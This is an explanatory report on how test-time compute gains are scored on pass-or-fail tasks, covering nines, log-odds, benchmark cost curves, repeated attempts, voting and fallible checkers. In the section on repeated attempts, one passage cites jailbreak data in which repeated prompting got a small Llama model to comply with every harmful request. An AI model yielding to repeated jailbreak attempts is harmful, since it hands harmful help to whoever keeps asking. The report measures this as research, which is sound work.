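# Scoring test-time compute on pass-or-fail tasks: success probability, log-odds and nines of reliability

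## What is scored when a model gets more compute on a pass-or-fail task?

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. Training fixes a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer, but the people who run the model can still decide how much computation to use on each question. The model may answer at once or reason for many pages first, and they may run it once or a hundred times. Researchers usually measure test-time compute in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, though some count dollars, arithmetic operations or attempts.

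More test-time compute usually brings more success, but each further step costs money, so people want to know how much it helps. A single attempt at a pass-or-fail task has only two outcomes. For example, a program either passes its hidden tests or fails them, and a final answer in mathematics either matches the correct one or doesn't. A score that can rise smoothly with compute therefore has to be calculated over many attempts or many tasks. Researchers calculate it in several ways, and the resulting scores do not rise at the same rate.

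### Ways of spending the compute

The simplest use of extra compute is longer reasoning, in which the model uses the additional tokens to extend or revise a single line of reasoning. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a model that starts from a mistaken idea can then recover only by correcting itself, because it has no other line in progress. Many recent models learn during training when to stop reasoning, which Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) call internal scaling in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*. A model can also criticise its finished answer and write a new one, but researchers dispute whether this helps. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which self-correction gave no reliable gain.

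The operator can instead run the model several times on the same question, with some randomness in each run, and use a rule to choose which answer to submit. Voting picks the most common final answer. With checking, the operator runs each candidate program on examples, or has a second model score the candidates and keeps the best. Independent attempts suit tasks with an automatic check, as Ji and colleagues note, because a unit test can find one correct program among many wrong ones, while voting fails when the attempts share a mistake. Search applies the same idea to unfinished solutions by scoring several beginnings, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest.

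A test can also let the model submit repeatedly, which is common in tests of agents, models that use tools over many steps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per run on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers within a run. After each submission, the model learned whether its answer was correct in one condition and received only an acknowledgement in the other.

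What counts as one attempt varies widely between studies. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows 131,072 tokens for a single answer in mathematics and 393,216 for a single agent episode, which consists of many calls to the model. A single attempt at one of its programming tasks may include a trial run on public examples. In its office-type workflows, the agent's actions change the environment, so nobody can discard a bad attempt and draw another. A success rate therefore describes a whole system, including its prompt, tools, selection rule and stopping rule, at a stated budget. Hariri and colleagues argue that researchers should report it that way.

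### Three quantities that share a name

The success probability, p, of a single task is the chance that a given system passes it when run in a stated way with a stated amount of compute. Researchers estimate p by running the system on the task repeatedly. For example, one of OpenAI's internal models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, a question open since 1946. After verifying the proof, OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models succeeded on that problem with different amounts of test-time compute.

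Most published figures come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, with one attempt at each. The share of tasks passed estimates the average success probability, (1/Q) Σ p_q, where Q is the number of tasks and p_q is the success probability on task q.

Other figures give the share of tasks that the system passes at least once in k attempts. The chance of doing so on a single task is called pass@k, and its average over a benchmark is called coverage. The chance that all k attempts succeed is called pass^k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k.

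These numbers can differ widely. Hariri and colleagues took 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, and collected 80 answers to each from gpt-oss, an open-weight model by OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting. Of all the answers, 45.03% were correct. The model answered 81.94% of the questions correctly at least once (all but 650) and 9.47% correctly all 80 times (341 questions). A reader who saw only one of these percentages, labeled "success rate", could badly misjudge the other two.

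Coverage also differs from the share of submissions that are correct, which Yang and colleagues write as coverage times the chance of picking a correct candidate when one exists. They then held the candidates fixed and changed only how one was picked. For 500 programming cases (five models on 100 tasks), a model acting as judge yielded 376 correct submissions, and a rule that preferred the program passing the most public examples yielded 453. Part of the judge's shortfall arose because it sometimes failed to return a usable choice. Keeping an available candidate in those cases recovered 61 submissions.

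Repeated submission makes it harder to separate coverage from the success of a delivered answer. McFadyen and colleagues credit a run on a pass-or-fail task if any of its submissions was correct, even in the condition where the model had no way of knowing which one was correct, so their curves are closer to coverage. When they scored runs by the first or the last submission instead, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

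An average score also doesn't show whether a second attempt is worth the extra compute. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of passing each of the 100 tasks on one benchmark, while on another it always passes 50 tasks and never passes the other 50. Its expected score with one attempt per task is 50% on both. With ten independent attempts per task, expected coverage (the share of tasks passed at least once) rises to 99.9% on the first benchmark but stays at 50% on the second (own arithmetic).

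A benchmark score can rise because the system passes tasks it could not pass before, or because it more often passes tasks it could already pass. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach and reliability. They count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, and they define reliability as the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly treats consistency across repeated runs under identical conditions as a dimension of reliability independent of raw capability.

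### Error rate, nines and log-odds

Three other measures give the same information as the success probability p. The error rate is 1 − p. The number of nines is −log10(1 − p), which is 1 at 90%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%, so each additional nine means a tenfold cut in errors. The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. They are −2.20 at 10%, zero at 50% and 2.20 at 90%, where the ratio is 9 to 1. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, while the number of nines is zero at p = 0 and has no upper limit.

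The values below are own arithmetic from these definitions.

| Success probability p | Error rate | Number of nines | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.22 | −0.41 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 3 | 6.91 |

Halving the error rate adds 0.30 nines wherever it happens, which is why 95% comes to 1.30 nines and not 1.5. Engineers have long used the scale for equipment that must hardly ever fail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, carry it over to language models with the comparison of 99.9% and 99.999%: in a million queries the first leaves 1,000 failures and the second leaves 10. (They call this gap an order of magnitude. It is two.)

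Applying the same formulas to a benchmark average can be misleading. An average of 90% converts to one nine, but the system could be failing each task one time in ten, or always solving 90 tasks out of 100 and always failing the other ten. "One nine" describes what a user can expect on a particular task only in the first case.

### The problem as METR states it

In a July 2026 note on metrics of agent capability, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes each agent by a curve of its score against expenditure, which may be money, tokens or time. On a pass-or-fail task, the score can be the probability of success, p, as it is in many published curves. METR accepts this practice with a qualification. In some uses, each further gain in reliability matters more than the last, so utility may be convex in p, and a rise from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than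 one from 40% to 45%. METR suggests the number of nines as one remedy. It adds that a success rate among attempted answers is insufficient if the agent may decline to answer.

The note is mainly about single tasks. According to a footnote, the score could also be the share of a benchmark passed, which is "probably fine" if the overall pass rate captures everything relevant about the agent. That could hold if every task is equally valuable, or if the order of difficulty is the same for all agents. The author is wary of claiming more, and the examples above suggest that this caution is justified.

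METR's example has to end below 100% before anyone can calculate with it, because at p = 1 the error rate is zero and the number of nines is infinite. On the proposed scale, the step from 95% to 100% is therefore infinitely larger than any step in the middle. Log-odds have the same defect. Going from 95% to 99% instead adds 0.70 nines, while going from 40% to 44% adds 0.03. In log-odds, the same two steps add 1.65 and 0.16 (own arithmetic). The upper step is thus about 23 times larger in nines and 10 times larger in log-odds, while the two steps are equal in plain probability. Someone who is convinced that reliability matters more near the top still has to decide how much more, and neither formula was derived from actual losses.

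Value is convex in p if each further point of success is worth more than the last, and concave if it is worth less. The same agent doing the same task can produce either, depending on how its work is used. Suppose an agent processes invoices and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If a firm earns a fixed fee per correct invoice, every point is worth the same and value is linear in p. If the client accepts invoices only in batches of ten and rejects the whole batch for a single mistake, the chance of an accepted batch is p^10. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts that chance from 60% to 90%, while raising p from 0.40 to 0.44 adds less than two hundredths of a percentage point, so value is convex. If instead the firm can spot a wrong invoice at once and have the agent try again, the chance of a correct invoice within two tries is 1 − (1 − p)². The step from 0.40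 to 0.44 then adds 4.6 points and the step from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.24, so value is concave (own arithmetic throughout).

As a measure of value, the number of nines is a convex function of success probability over the whole range. Log-odds are convex above 50% and concave below it, so they give extra weight to gains near 0% as well as near 100%. It is debatable which shape fits real uses, and METR leaves the question open with its wording ("may be", "can be").

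### Response and worth

How a score responds to compute is a separate question from what the score is worth. Experiments can answer the first question. The response is usually expressed as returns, the gain in the chosen score for each tenfold increase in compute. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, measure the remaining growth of their curves in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Answering the second question requires knowing something about the user. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses "utility function" in this sense, for any function that evaluates how much a gain in capability matters for some real-world aim. It gives the example of two software engineers with coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within that interval, a goal with a ceiling at 100%. The second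 wants the agent to carry out the longest task it can within a tolerable error rate, a goal with no ceiling.

Let C be compute and V(p) the value of a success probability p. The value of a little more compute is the product of two slopes, V′(p) × dp/d(log C). The first depends on how the output is used, and the second depends on the system. Suppose ten times as much compute raises p from 0.40 to 0.45 on one kind of invoice and from 0.95 to 0.96 on another. The gain in probability is five times as large on the first kind. Under the all-or-nothing batches of ten, however, the extra compute raises the chance of an accepted batch by about 0.02 percentage points on the first kind and 6.6 points on the second (own arithmetic).

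## What changes when the same results are put on another scale?

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line as test-time compute increased. The compute axis was logarithmic, so equal distances along it represented equal multiples of compute, and OpenAI left the numbers off it.

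The philosopher Toby Ord criticised this kind of presentation in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He suggested the name "log-x chart" for one that plots a score on an ordinary vertical axis against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score multiplies the compute required by the same factor, so compute grows exponentially even though the line looks like steady progress. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord later estimated that a hundredfold increase in compute had raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%. If the line was exactly straight, the second 30 points took ten times as much additional compute as the first 30 (own arithmetic).

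Ord considers needing exponentially more compute a typical sign of brute force, though he grants that refined methods sometimes need it too. For comparison he used *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 experiment in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best solution. Its curves were also close to straight between about 20% and 80%, so a log-x chart alone couldn't show that o1 did better than repeated guessing, though Ord suspected that it did.

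All of this assumes that the percentage point is the right unit of progress. The same results can form an upward-bending curve on a different vertical axis.

### One curve on three scales

Suppose a system passes a task half the time with one unit of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points to its success rate. The table shows each gain in percentage points, nines and log-odds, calculated for this report from these invented figures.

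| Compute | Success probability | Gain in points | Gain in nines | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | | | |
| 10 | 60% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 70% | 10 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points to the success rate, but the last increase adds about three times as many nines as the first and twice as much in log-odds. This is because the first increase removes a fifth of the errors (from 50% to 40%), while the last removes half of them (from 20% to 10%).

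Ord's complaint about the growing compute needed for each gain still applies on the other scales, but less strongly. Between the first increase and the last, the compute spent per percentage point rises 1,000-fold. It rises 500-fold per unit of log-odds and about 320-fold per nine (own arithmetic).

Returns can also shrink in success probability while staying constant in nines or log-odds. A second system might also go from 50% to 60% with its first tenfold increase in compute. If its returns in nines stay constant, the next three tenfold increases take it to 68%, 74% and 80%. If its returns in log-odds stay constant instead, it reaches 69%, 77% and 84% (own arithmetic). Both curves flatten visibly when success probability is plotted against log compute, so a reader might conclude that compute is losing its effect.

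A general rule converts the slopes. Let s be the slope of the success probability p at some point on the curve, measured per tenfold increase in compute. Then

- the slope in nines is s / ((1 − p) ln 10), where ln 10 is about 2.30;
- the slope in log-odds is s / (p(1 − p)).

A slope of ten percentage points per tenfold increase in compute equals a slope of 0.09 nines at p = 0.5, 0.43 at p = 0.9 and 4.3 at p = 0.99. The slope in nines rises with compute as long as the slope of p shrinks proportionally more slowly than the error rate.

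Near certainty, log-odds and nines differ by an almost constant factor, so it hardly matters which one is used to compare gains there. The choice matters more when the success probability is low. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, the same as going from 98% to 99%. In nines, the first step adds 0.004 and the second adds 0.30 (own arithmetic).

The acceleration in the table also shouldn't be extrapolated. If the line continued, the system would reach 99% at about 79,000 units of compute and 100% at 100,000. Reaching 99% would take eight times the compute of reaching 90%, and all the remaining nines together would need only another 26% (own arithmetic). The line therefore has to bend before it reaches 100%. As Ord notes, a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, and the straight stretch is the middle of an S-curve. Part of the acceleration in nines comes from measuring that middle stretch,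 so it isn't evidence of how much compute the third nine would take.

### The same conversion on real models

ARC Prize is a foundation that runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. It often tests a model at several reasoning-effort settings and reports the cost per task. The costs and scores below are for Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 and come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The three columns of returns, calculated here from them, show the gain per tenfold increase in cost.

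| Benchmark and change in effort | Cost per task | Score | Points | Nines | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, low to medium | $0.67 to $0.91 | 88.0% to 91.5% | 26 | 1.13 | 2.89 |
| ARC-AGI-1, medium to high | $0.91 to $1.04 | 91.5% to 92.0% | 8.6 | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| ARC-AGI-1, high to max | $1.04 to $2.33 | 92.0% to 92.5% | 1.4 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2, low to medium | $1.68 to $2.39 | 62.2% to 71.7% | 62 | 0.82 | 2.80 |
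| ARC-AGI-2, medium to high | $2.39 to $2.74 | 71.7% to 72.1% | 6.9 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

Within each benchmark, the choice of scale makes little difference. Returns on ARC-AGI-1 fall by a factor of 18 when measured in points and about 14 when measured in nines or log-odds, so the curve flattens on all three scales. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe such flattening as typical when reasoning time increases.

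Which benchmark gained more from extra spending depends on the scale, even though all three comparisons use the same eight numbers. Between low and medium effort, returns in points were more than twice as large on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. In nines they were about 40% larger on ARC-AGI-1, and in log-odds they were nearly equal.

These figures need some caution, because a half-point difference would be only two tasks even on the public ARC-AGI-1 set, which has 400. Nines calculated from an average are also less informative if a model always fails the same tasks, as seems likely here. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten of the models listed since June 2026, from three companies, score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and none scores higher, which suggests that they all fail the same few tasks.

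A higher effort setting also doesn't always mean higher spending. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a run at maximum effort that scored 62.7% for $26,098 and one with reasoning effort set to "none" that scored 35.2% for $49,791. Total cost also fell as effort rose on ARC Prize's other test setup. A chart with effort levels on the horizontal axis would not show this. These scores also shouldn't be converted into nines, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't report a pass rate. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the score compares a model's efficiency in actions with a human baseline.

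ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a compute limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. This increase in compute, more than two tenfold steps, added 12 points and nearly halved the errors, a gain of 0.29 nines. On the public set of puzzles, the same two configurations scored 82.8% and 91.5%, according to Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. That gain was smaller in points (8.7) but slightly larger in nines (0.31). The returns were modest on either scale, at about 5 points or 0.13 nines per tenfold increase on the first set (own arithmetic).

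### What rescaling cannot change

Nines and log-odds both increase with the success probability p, so if one system beats another on a given task at a given budget, it does so on all three scales and on any other increasing scale.

The same holds for models compared on cost as well as score. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models on an index built from several tests, found that for every effort level of GPT-5.6 Terra, some setting of its sibling models Sol or Luna scored higher at no extra cost, or as high for less money. Stretching the index would not change this result, because it would keep the scores in the same order.

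The compute needed to reach a fixed target doesn't depend on the scale either. In the invented example, 90%, one nine and log-odds of 2.20 are the same success rate, which the system reaches at 10,000 units. Costs can therefore be compared at an equal score without deciding how much a point is worth. For example, Artificial Analysis reported that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's index score at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable.

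Some of Ord's own comparisons do not depend on the scale. He estimates that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much test-time compute, or 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for correct answers). Both figures refer to the same two scores, so the contrast would be the same in nines. The 10,000 figure is partly an extrapolation, because o1's training curve ran only from about one-third to two-thirds accuracy on the benchmark.

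Cost at a fixed score also shows progress over time. Ord put the cost of the high-compute o3 preview at about $3,000 per task, on puzzles that an untrained person would solve for $3. He guessed that AI systems would take years, but fewer than six, to exceed its 88% score at human-level cost. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.5% for $0.91 per task in 2026. The $3,000 was an outside estimate, since OpenAI hadn't published a price for that configuration, but the fall in cost would be very steep even if the estimate were far off.

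METR defines the measure as the smallest expenditure at which a model attains the chosen score, so it is undefined for a model that never reaches that score. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* lists two versions of o3: the preview, in its low-compute configuration, at 75.7% for $200 per task, and the later public release at 60.8% for $0.50. The release was 400 times cheaper, but it has no listed cost at a target of 75%, and the preview has no listed result near 60%.

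METR doubts that each new generation of models simply cuts the cost of every score by the same factor, which would let one ratio describe the whole improvement. Its reason is that newer models seem to reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any expenditure. McFadyen and colleagues likewise attribute the gains between generations mainly to reach and reliability, and less to improved efficiency. Ord similarly argued that shifting a curve to the left on a log-x chart is only a constant saving, while a steeper slope or a higher plateau would be a more substantial advance.

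Where a curve is nearly flat, a small change in the target score changes the cost a lot. For Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-1, a target of 92.0% costs $1.04 per task and a target of 92.5% costs $2.33, so a half-point measurement error would make the cost estimate wrong by a factor of about two. Fixed targets therefore work best on the steep part of the curve, and they should be based on what the user needs.

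### Averages over several tasks

The scales can disagree once someone averages over tasks. In an invented example, system A passes one task with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.99, while system B passes them with probabilities 0.70 and 0.80.

| | First task | Second task | Mean probability | Mean nines | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.745 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
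| System B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.61 | 1.12 |

B has a slightly higher mean probability, but A does far better on mean nines and mean log-odds. This is because averaging nines is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the error rates, which for two tasks is the square root of their product. That mean is 7% for A, because one of its error rates is very small, and 24% for B.

The ranking can also depend on whether averaging or conversion comes first. Averaging the probabilities and then converting the averages gives 0.59 nines for A and 0.60 for B, so B is ahead again. A report of "average nines" is therefore ambiguous unless it states which step came first. Averaging nines also fails when a system passes every recorded run of even one task, because the mean is then infinite.

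Both averages are arithmetically correct. If a user runs each task a hundred times, A makes 51 errors and B makes 50, so mean probability correctly reflects the number of failures. A user who wants to delegate only the second task would choose A, but would do better to look at the results for that task than at either average.

This example also qualifies METR's suggestion that an overall pass rate might be enough if all agents find the same tasks harder. That is true when each agent either always passes or always fails a given task, because the pass rate then determines which tasks it passes. It isn't true when agents pass a task only some of the time. A and B both find the first task harder, but their order still depends on the scale. If one system is at least as good as another on every task, however, it scores at least as high on every average of this kind.

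The two rows could also describe one system at two compute budgets. If extra compute changed B's probabilities into A's, the mean probability would fall slightly, but the mean number of nines would nearly double.

### Scores built from slopes

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a metric called Scaling, which condenses the relation between compute and success into one number. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples, then controlled how long it reasoned. They cut the reasoning off to shorten it, and to lengthen it they kept the model from stopping and appended the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its answer. Lengthening the reasoning raised accuracy on AIME from 50% to 57%, and accuracy levelled off after about six extensions.

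Scaling is the average slope between all pairs of tested budgets, with accuracy and reasoning tokens both on linear axes. Every percentage point therefore counts the same, and so does every additional token, whether it is the hundredth or the hundred-thousandth. Where returns are roughly logarithmic, counting tokens equally makes the score depend heavily on the smallest budgets. On the invented curve from 50% to 90%, the single pair of budgets 1 and 10 supplies 74% of the total. Without the smallest budget, the same system's score would have been only a sixth as large (own arithmetic). Scaling values are thus comparable only between experiments that used nearly the same budgets.

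*ARISE* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out another weakness of the Scaling metric when accuracy falls as compute grows. A model that loses five points over 10,000 additional tokens has a gentler downward slope than one that loses five points over 1,000, so it scores higher despite wasting more tokens. An aggregate slope also hides tasks that the model passes with less compute but fails with more.

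The ARISE metric compares each task's result at one compute level with its result at the next. A change from wrong to right adds the old token count divided by the new one, and a change from right to wrong subtracts the new count divided by the old. With twice the tokens, a gain adds 0.5 and a loss subtracts 2; with ten times the tokens, the values are 0.1 and 10. ARISE sums these values for each task, then averages the sums over all tasks. Because it uses token ratios, ARISE is closer to a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples of compute.

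The two metrics can rank models in opposite orders. On AIME, Yin and colleagues give gpt-oss-20B a Scaling value about nine times that of the much smaller Qwen-3-0.6B, but its ARISE score is lower, at −0.40 against 0.29.

The losses that ARISE penalises occur in current models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows which of 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks the model passed at high and at maximum effort. At maximum effort, it passed eight tasks that it failed at high effort, and failed three that it passed at high effort (own count). The pass rate rose by about four points, and so did not fall when converted to nines or log-odds, which both rose too. The ARISE score for the change would be negative if maximum effort used more than about 1.6 times the tokens on each task, because the three heavily weighted losses would then outweigh the eight gains (own arithmetic).

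It is hard to know from one recorded result per setting whether more reasoning really harmed those three tasks. A task with a 50% chance of success at both settings would change from wrong to right a quarter of the time, and from right to wrong equally often. If the tokens double, its expected ARISE contribution from single runs is −0.375, even though the extra compute had no effect (own arithmetic). Yin and colleagues reduce this bias by running each task three to ten times, with more runs where results vary most. Averaging over a few runs doesn't remove it completely, so a moderately negative ARISE score may partly reflect inconsistency between runs.

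## What returns does theory predict for each way of spending compute?

A chart of past results cannot show whether returns will continue beyond the compute budgets tested. For the simpler ways of using compute, a short probability calculation shows how fast errors should fall, which scale makes the curve a straight line, and whether the curve has a ceiling. Worked examples without a named source are this report's own arithmetic.

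### Repeated attempts with a perfect checker

Suppose a system passes a task with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. Software that verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof comes close to this. The failure rate is then one minus pass@k, or (1 − p)^k. Taking logarithms gives

number of nines = k × (−log10(1 − p)).

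The number of nines therefore grows in proportion to the number of attempts. At p = 0.2, each attempt adds 0.097 nines, so each nine takes about 10 attempts. The system reaches 90% with 11 attempts, 99% with 21 and 99.9% with 31. At p = 0.02, each nine takes about 114 attempts.

The line is straight only when attempts are plotted on a linear axis. Each tenfold increase in compute adds ten times as many nines as the one before. At p = 0.2, going from 1 attempt to 10 adds 0.87 nines, and going from 10 to 100 adds 8.7. Benchmark scores rarely rise like this, even with a good checker, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

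### Tasks of mixed difficulty

Suppose instead that the tasks on a benchmark have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts at each task is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

Reaching 90% coverage now takes 9 attempts per task, 99% takes 99 and 99.9% takes 999. Each additional nine takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before, so the number of nines grows almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. After k attempts, the probability of success is k/(k + 1) and the probability of failure is 1/(k + 1). The odds of success are therefore k, and the log-odds are ln k, which grows exactly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

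Later attempts succeed less often because the early ones pass the easy tasks and leave the harder ones, not because the system gets worse at any task. For a task drawn from this even spread, the first attempt succeeds half the time. If the first eight attempts fail, the ninth succeeds 10% of the time, and after 98 failures the next attempt succeeds 1% of the time.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured such curves on models that are now old, with 10,000 attempts per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. For most models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage c approximately followed a power law in the number of attempts k, ln c ≈ ak^b, with a and b both negative. The fit was poor for one model on a set of formal proofs. When coverage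 is near 100%, −ln c nearly equals the share of tasks still unsolved, so the formula implies that failures fall as a power of k.

That result was puzzling, because the failure rate on each problem should fall exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on 128 of the mathematics problems and traced the power law to the hardest ones. They proved that the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), and that under mild conditions only such a density produces this power law. Their exponent has the opposite sign to Brown's, so b is positive from here on. If p is spread evenly across tasks, b = 1, and a smaller b means more tasks are close to impossible.

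When failure falls as k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts, cutting failure tenfold takes 10^(1/b) times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the two exponents below for the smallest and largest models of Pythia, an old family of open models, on the mathematics problems.

| Case | Exponent b | Increase in attempts for each further nine |
|---|---|---|
| Success probabilities spread evenly | 1 | 10-fold |
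| Intermediate example | 0.5 | 100-fold |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.370 | about 500-fold |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.194 | about 140,000-fold |

In all four rows, nines eventually grow linearly with log compute, but the slope ranges from one nine per tenfold increase in compute to less than a fifth of a nine. For the largest Pythia model, the fitted curve reaches 90% coverage at about 20,000 attempts per problem and 99% at about 11 million. Both figures are extrapolations, since the data end at 10,000 attempts.

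Extrapolating that far is risky because the later nines depend entirely on the few hardest tasks. If even the hardest task has a success probability well above zero, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially, much faster than under the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found this in data on jailbreaking, where an attempt succeeds if it gets a model to comply with a harmful request. One small Llama model complied with every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, and its failure curve fell faster than any power law. If some tasks are impossible for the system, coverage cannot exceed the share of possible ones. With 5% of tasks impossible, that limit is 95%, or 1.30 nines. The Pythia models solved no problems in one of Brown and colleagues' programming sets in 10,000 attempts per problem, but an experiment of that size cannot distinguish a success probability of zero from one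 in a million.

For forecasting, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend fitting the distribution of single-attempt success probabilities across tasks, including the number of tasks too hard to show any successes, and calculating the curve from that distribution. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the average curve.

### Majority voting

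Many tasks have no checker, so the operator has to choose among the candidates in another way, such as majority voting. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 60% of the time on 80% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Let q be the chance that the majority of k votes is right on a question of the easier kind, with k odd to avoid ties. By symmetry, the majority is right with probability 1 − q on the harder kind. Overall accuracy is

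0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

With one vote, q is 0.6 and accuracy is 56%. Accuracy rises to 65% with 11 votes and 79% with 101, and approaches 80% as q approaches 1. At that limit, the system gets every easier question right and every harder one wrong. Nines level off at 0.70 and log-odds at 1.39, so rescaling cannot turn this curve into a rising straight line.

Voting also reduces error slowly, even on questions where it works. If the model gets a question right with probability p, each additional vote in the long run multiplies the error by about √(4p(1 − p)). At p = 0.6, adding a nine of reliability takes roughly 110 votes, compared with 2.5 attempts with a perfect checker.

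For voting to work on a question with many possible answers, the correct answer has to be the most common one, but it doesn't need a majority. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that produces the correct answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 46% of the time. Its accuracy on that question falls toward zero as the number of votes grows.

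Overall accuracy can therefore rise and then fall. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions and explained it by the mix of easy and hard questions. For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 45% of the time on the others. Voting lifts accuracy from 76.5% to about 93% with 19 votes, after which it sinks towards 90%. The easy questions improve quickly and then have little left to gain, while the hard ones are still getting worse. (The condition for such a peak in the paper's main theorem has its inequality the other way round from this calculation, which uses the binomial formula directly.)

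In Brown and colleagues' experiment, increasing the attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 helped far more with a perfect checker than with voting. A Llama model's coverage on the mathematics set, which is its success rate with a perfect checker, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The best result from voting, or from a second model that scored the answers, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra attempts added about one nine to coverage but less than 0.01 nines to the accuracy of the selected answers.

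### Checkers that make mistakes

A checker that occasionally accepts a wrong answer also sets a ceiling. Let f be the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and suppose that it accepts all correct ones. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the answer it delivers is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.2 and f = 0.01, this is 0.2/0.208, or 96%, which is about 1.4 nines. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct. The chance of delivering a correct answer is therefore 87% with 10 attempts and 95% with 20, and it never exceeds 96%.

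At the ceiling, the odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds for a single attempt, p/(1 − p), divided by f. A checker with f = 0.01 therefore adds ln 100, or 4.61, to the log-odds of any task. A task with p = 0.02 starts at log-odds of −3.89, so its ceiling is a 67% chance of being correct. Cutting f tenfold adds 2.30 to the log-odds at the ceiling, or about one nine when success is nearly certain.

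If the checker's mistakes are independent from one run to the next, the operator can run it m times and require it to accept every time. The false-acceptance rate then falls from f to f^m, and the ceiling in log-odds rises in proportion to m. This can work when the checker is a model asked for a fresh verdict each time, but it doesn't help with a fixed set of unit tests, which returns the same result on every run.

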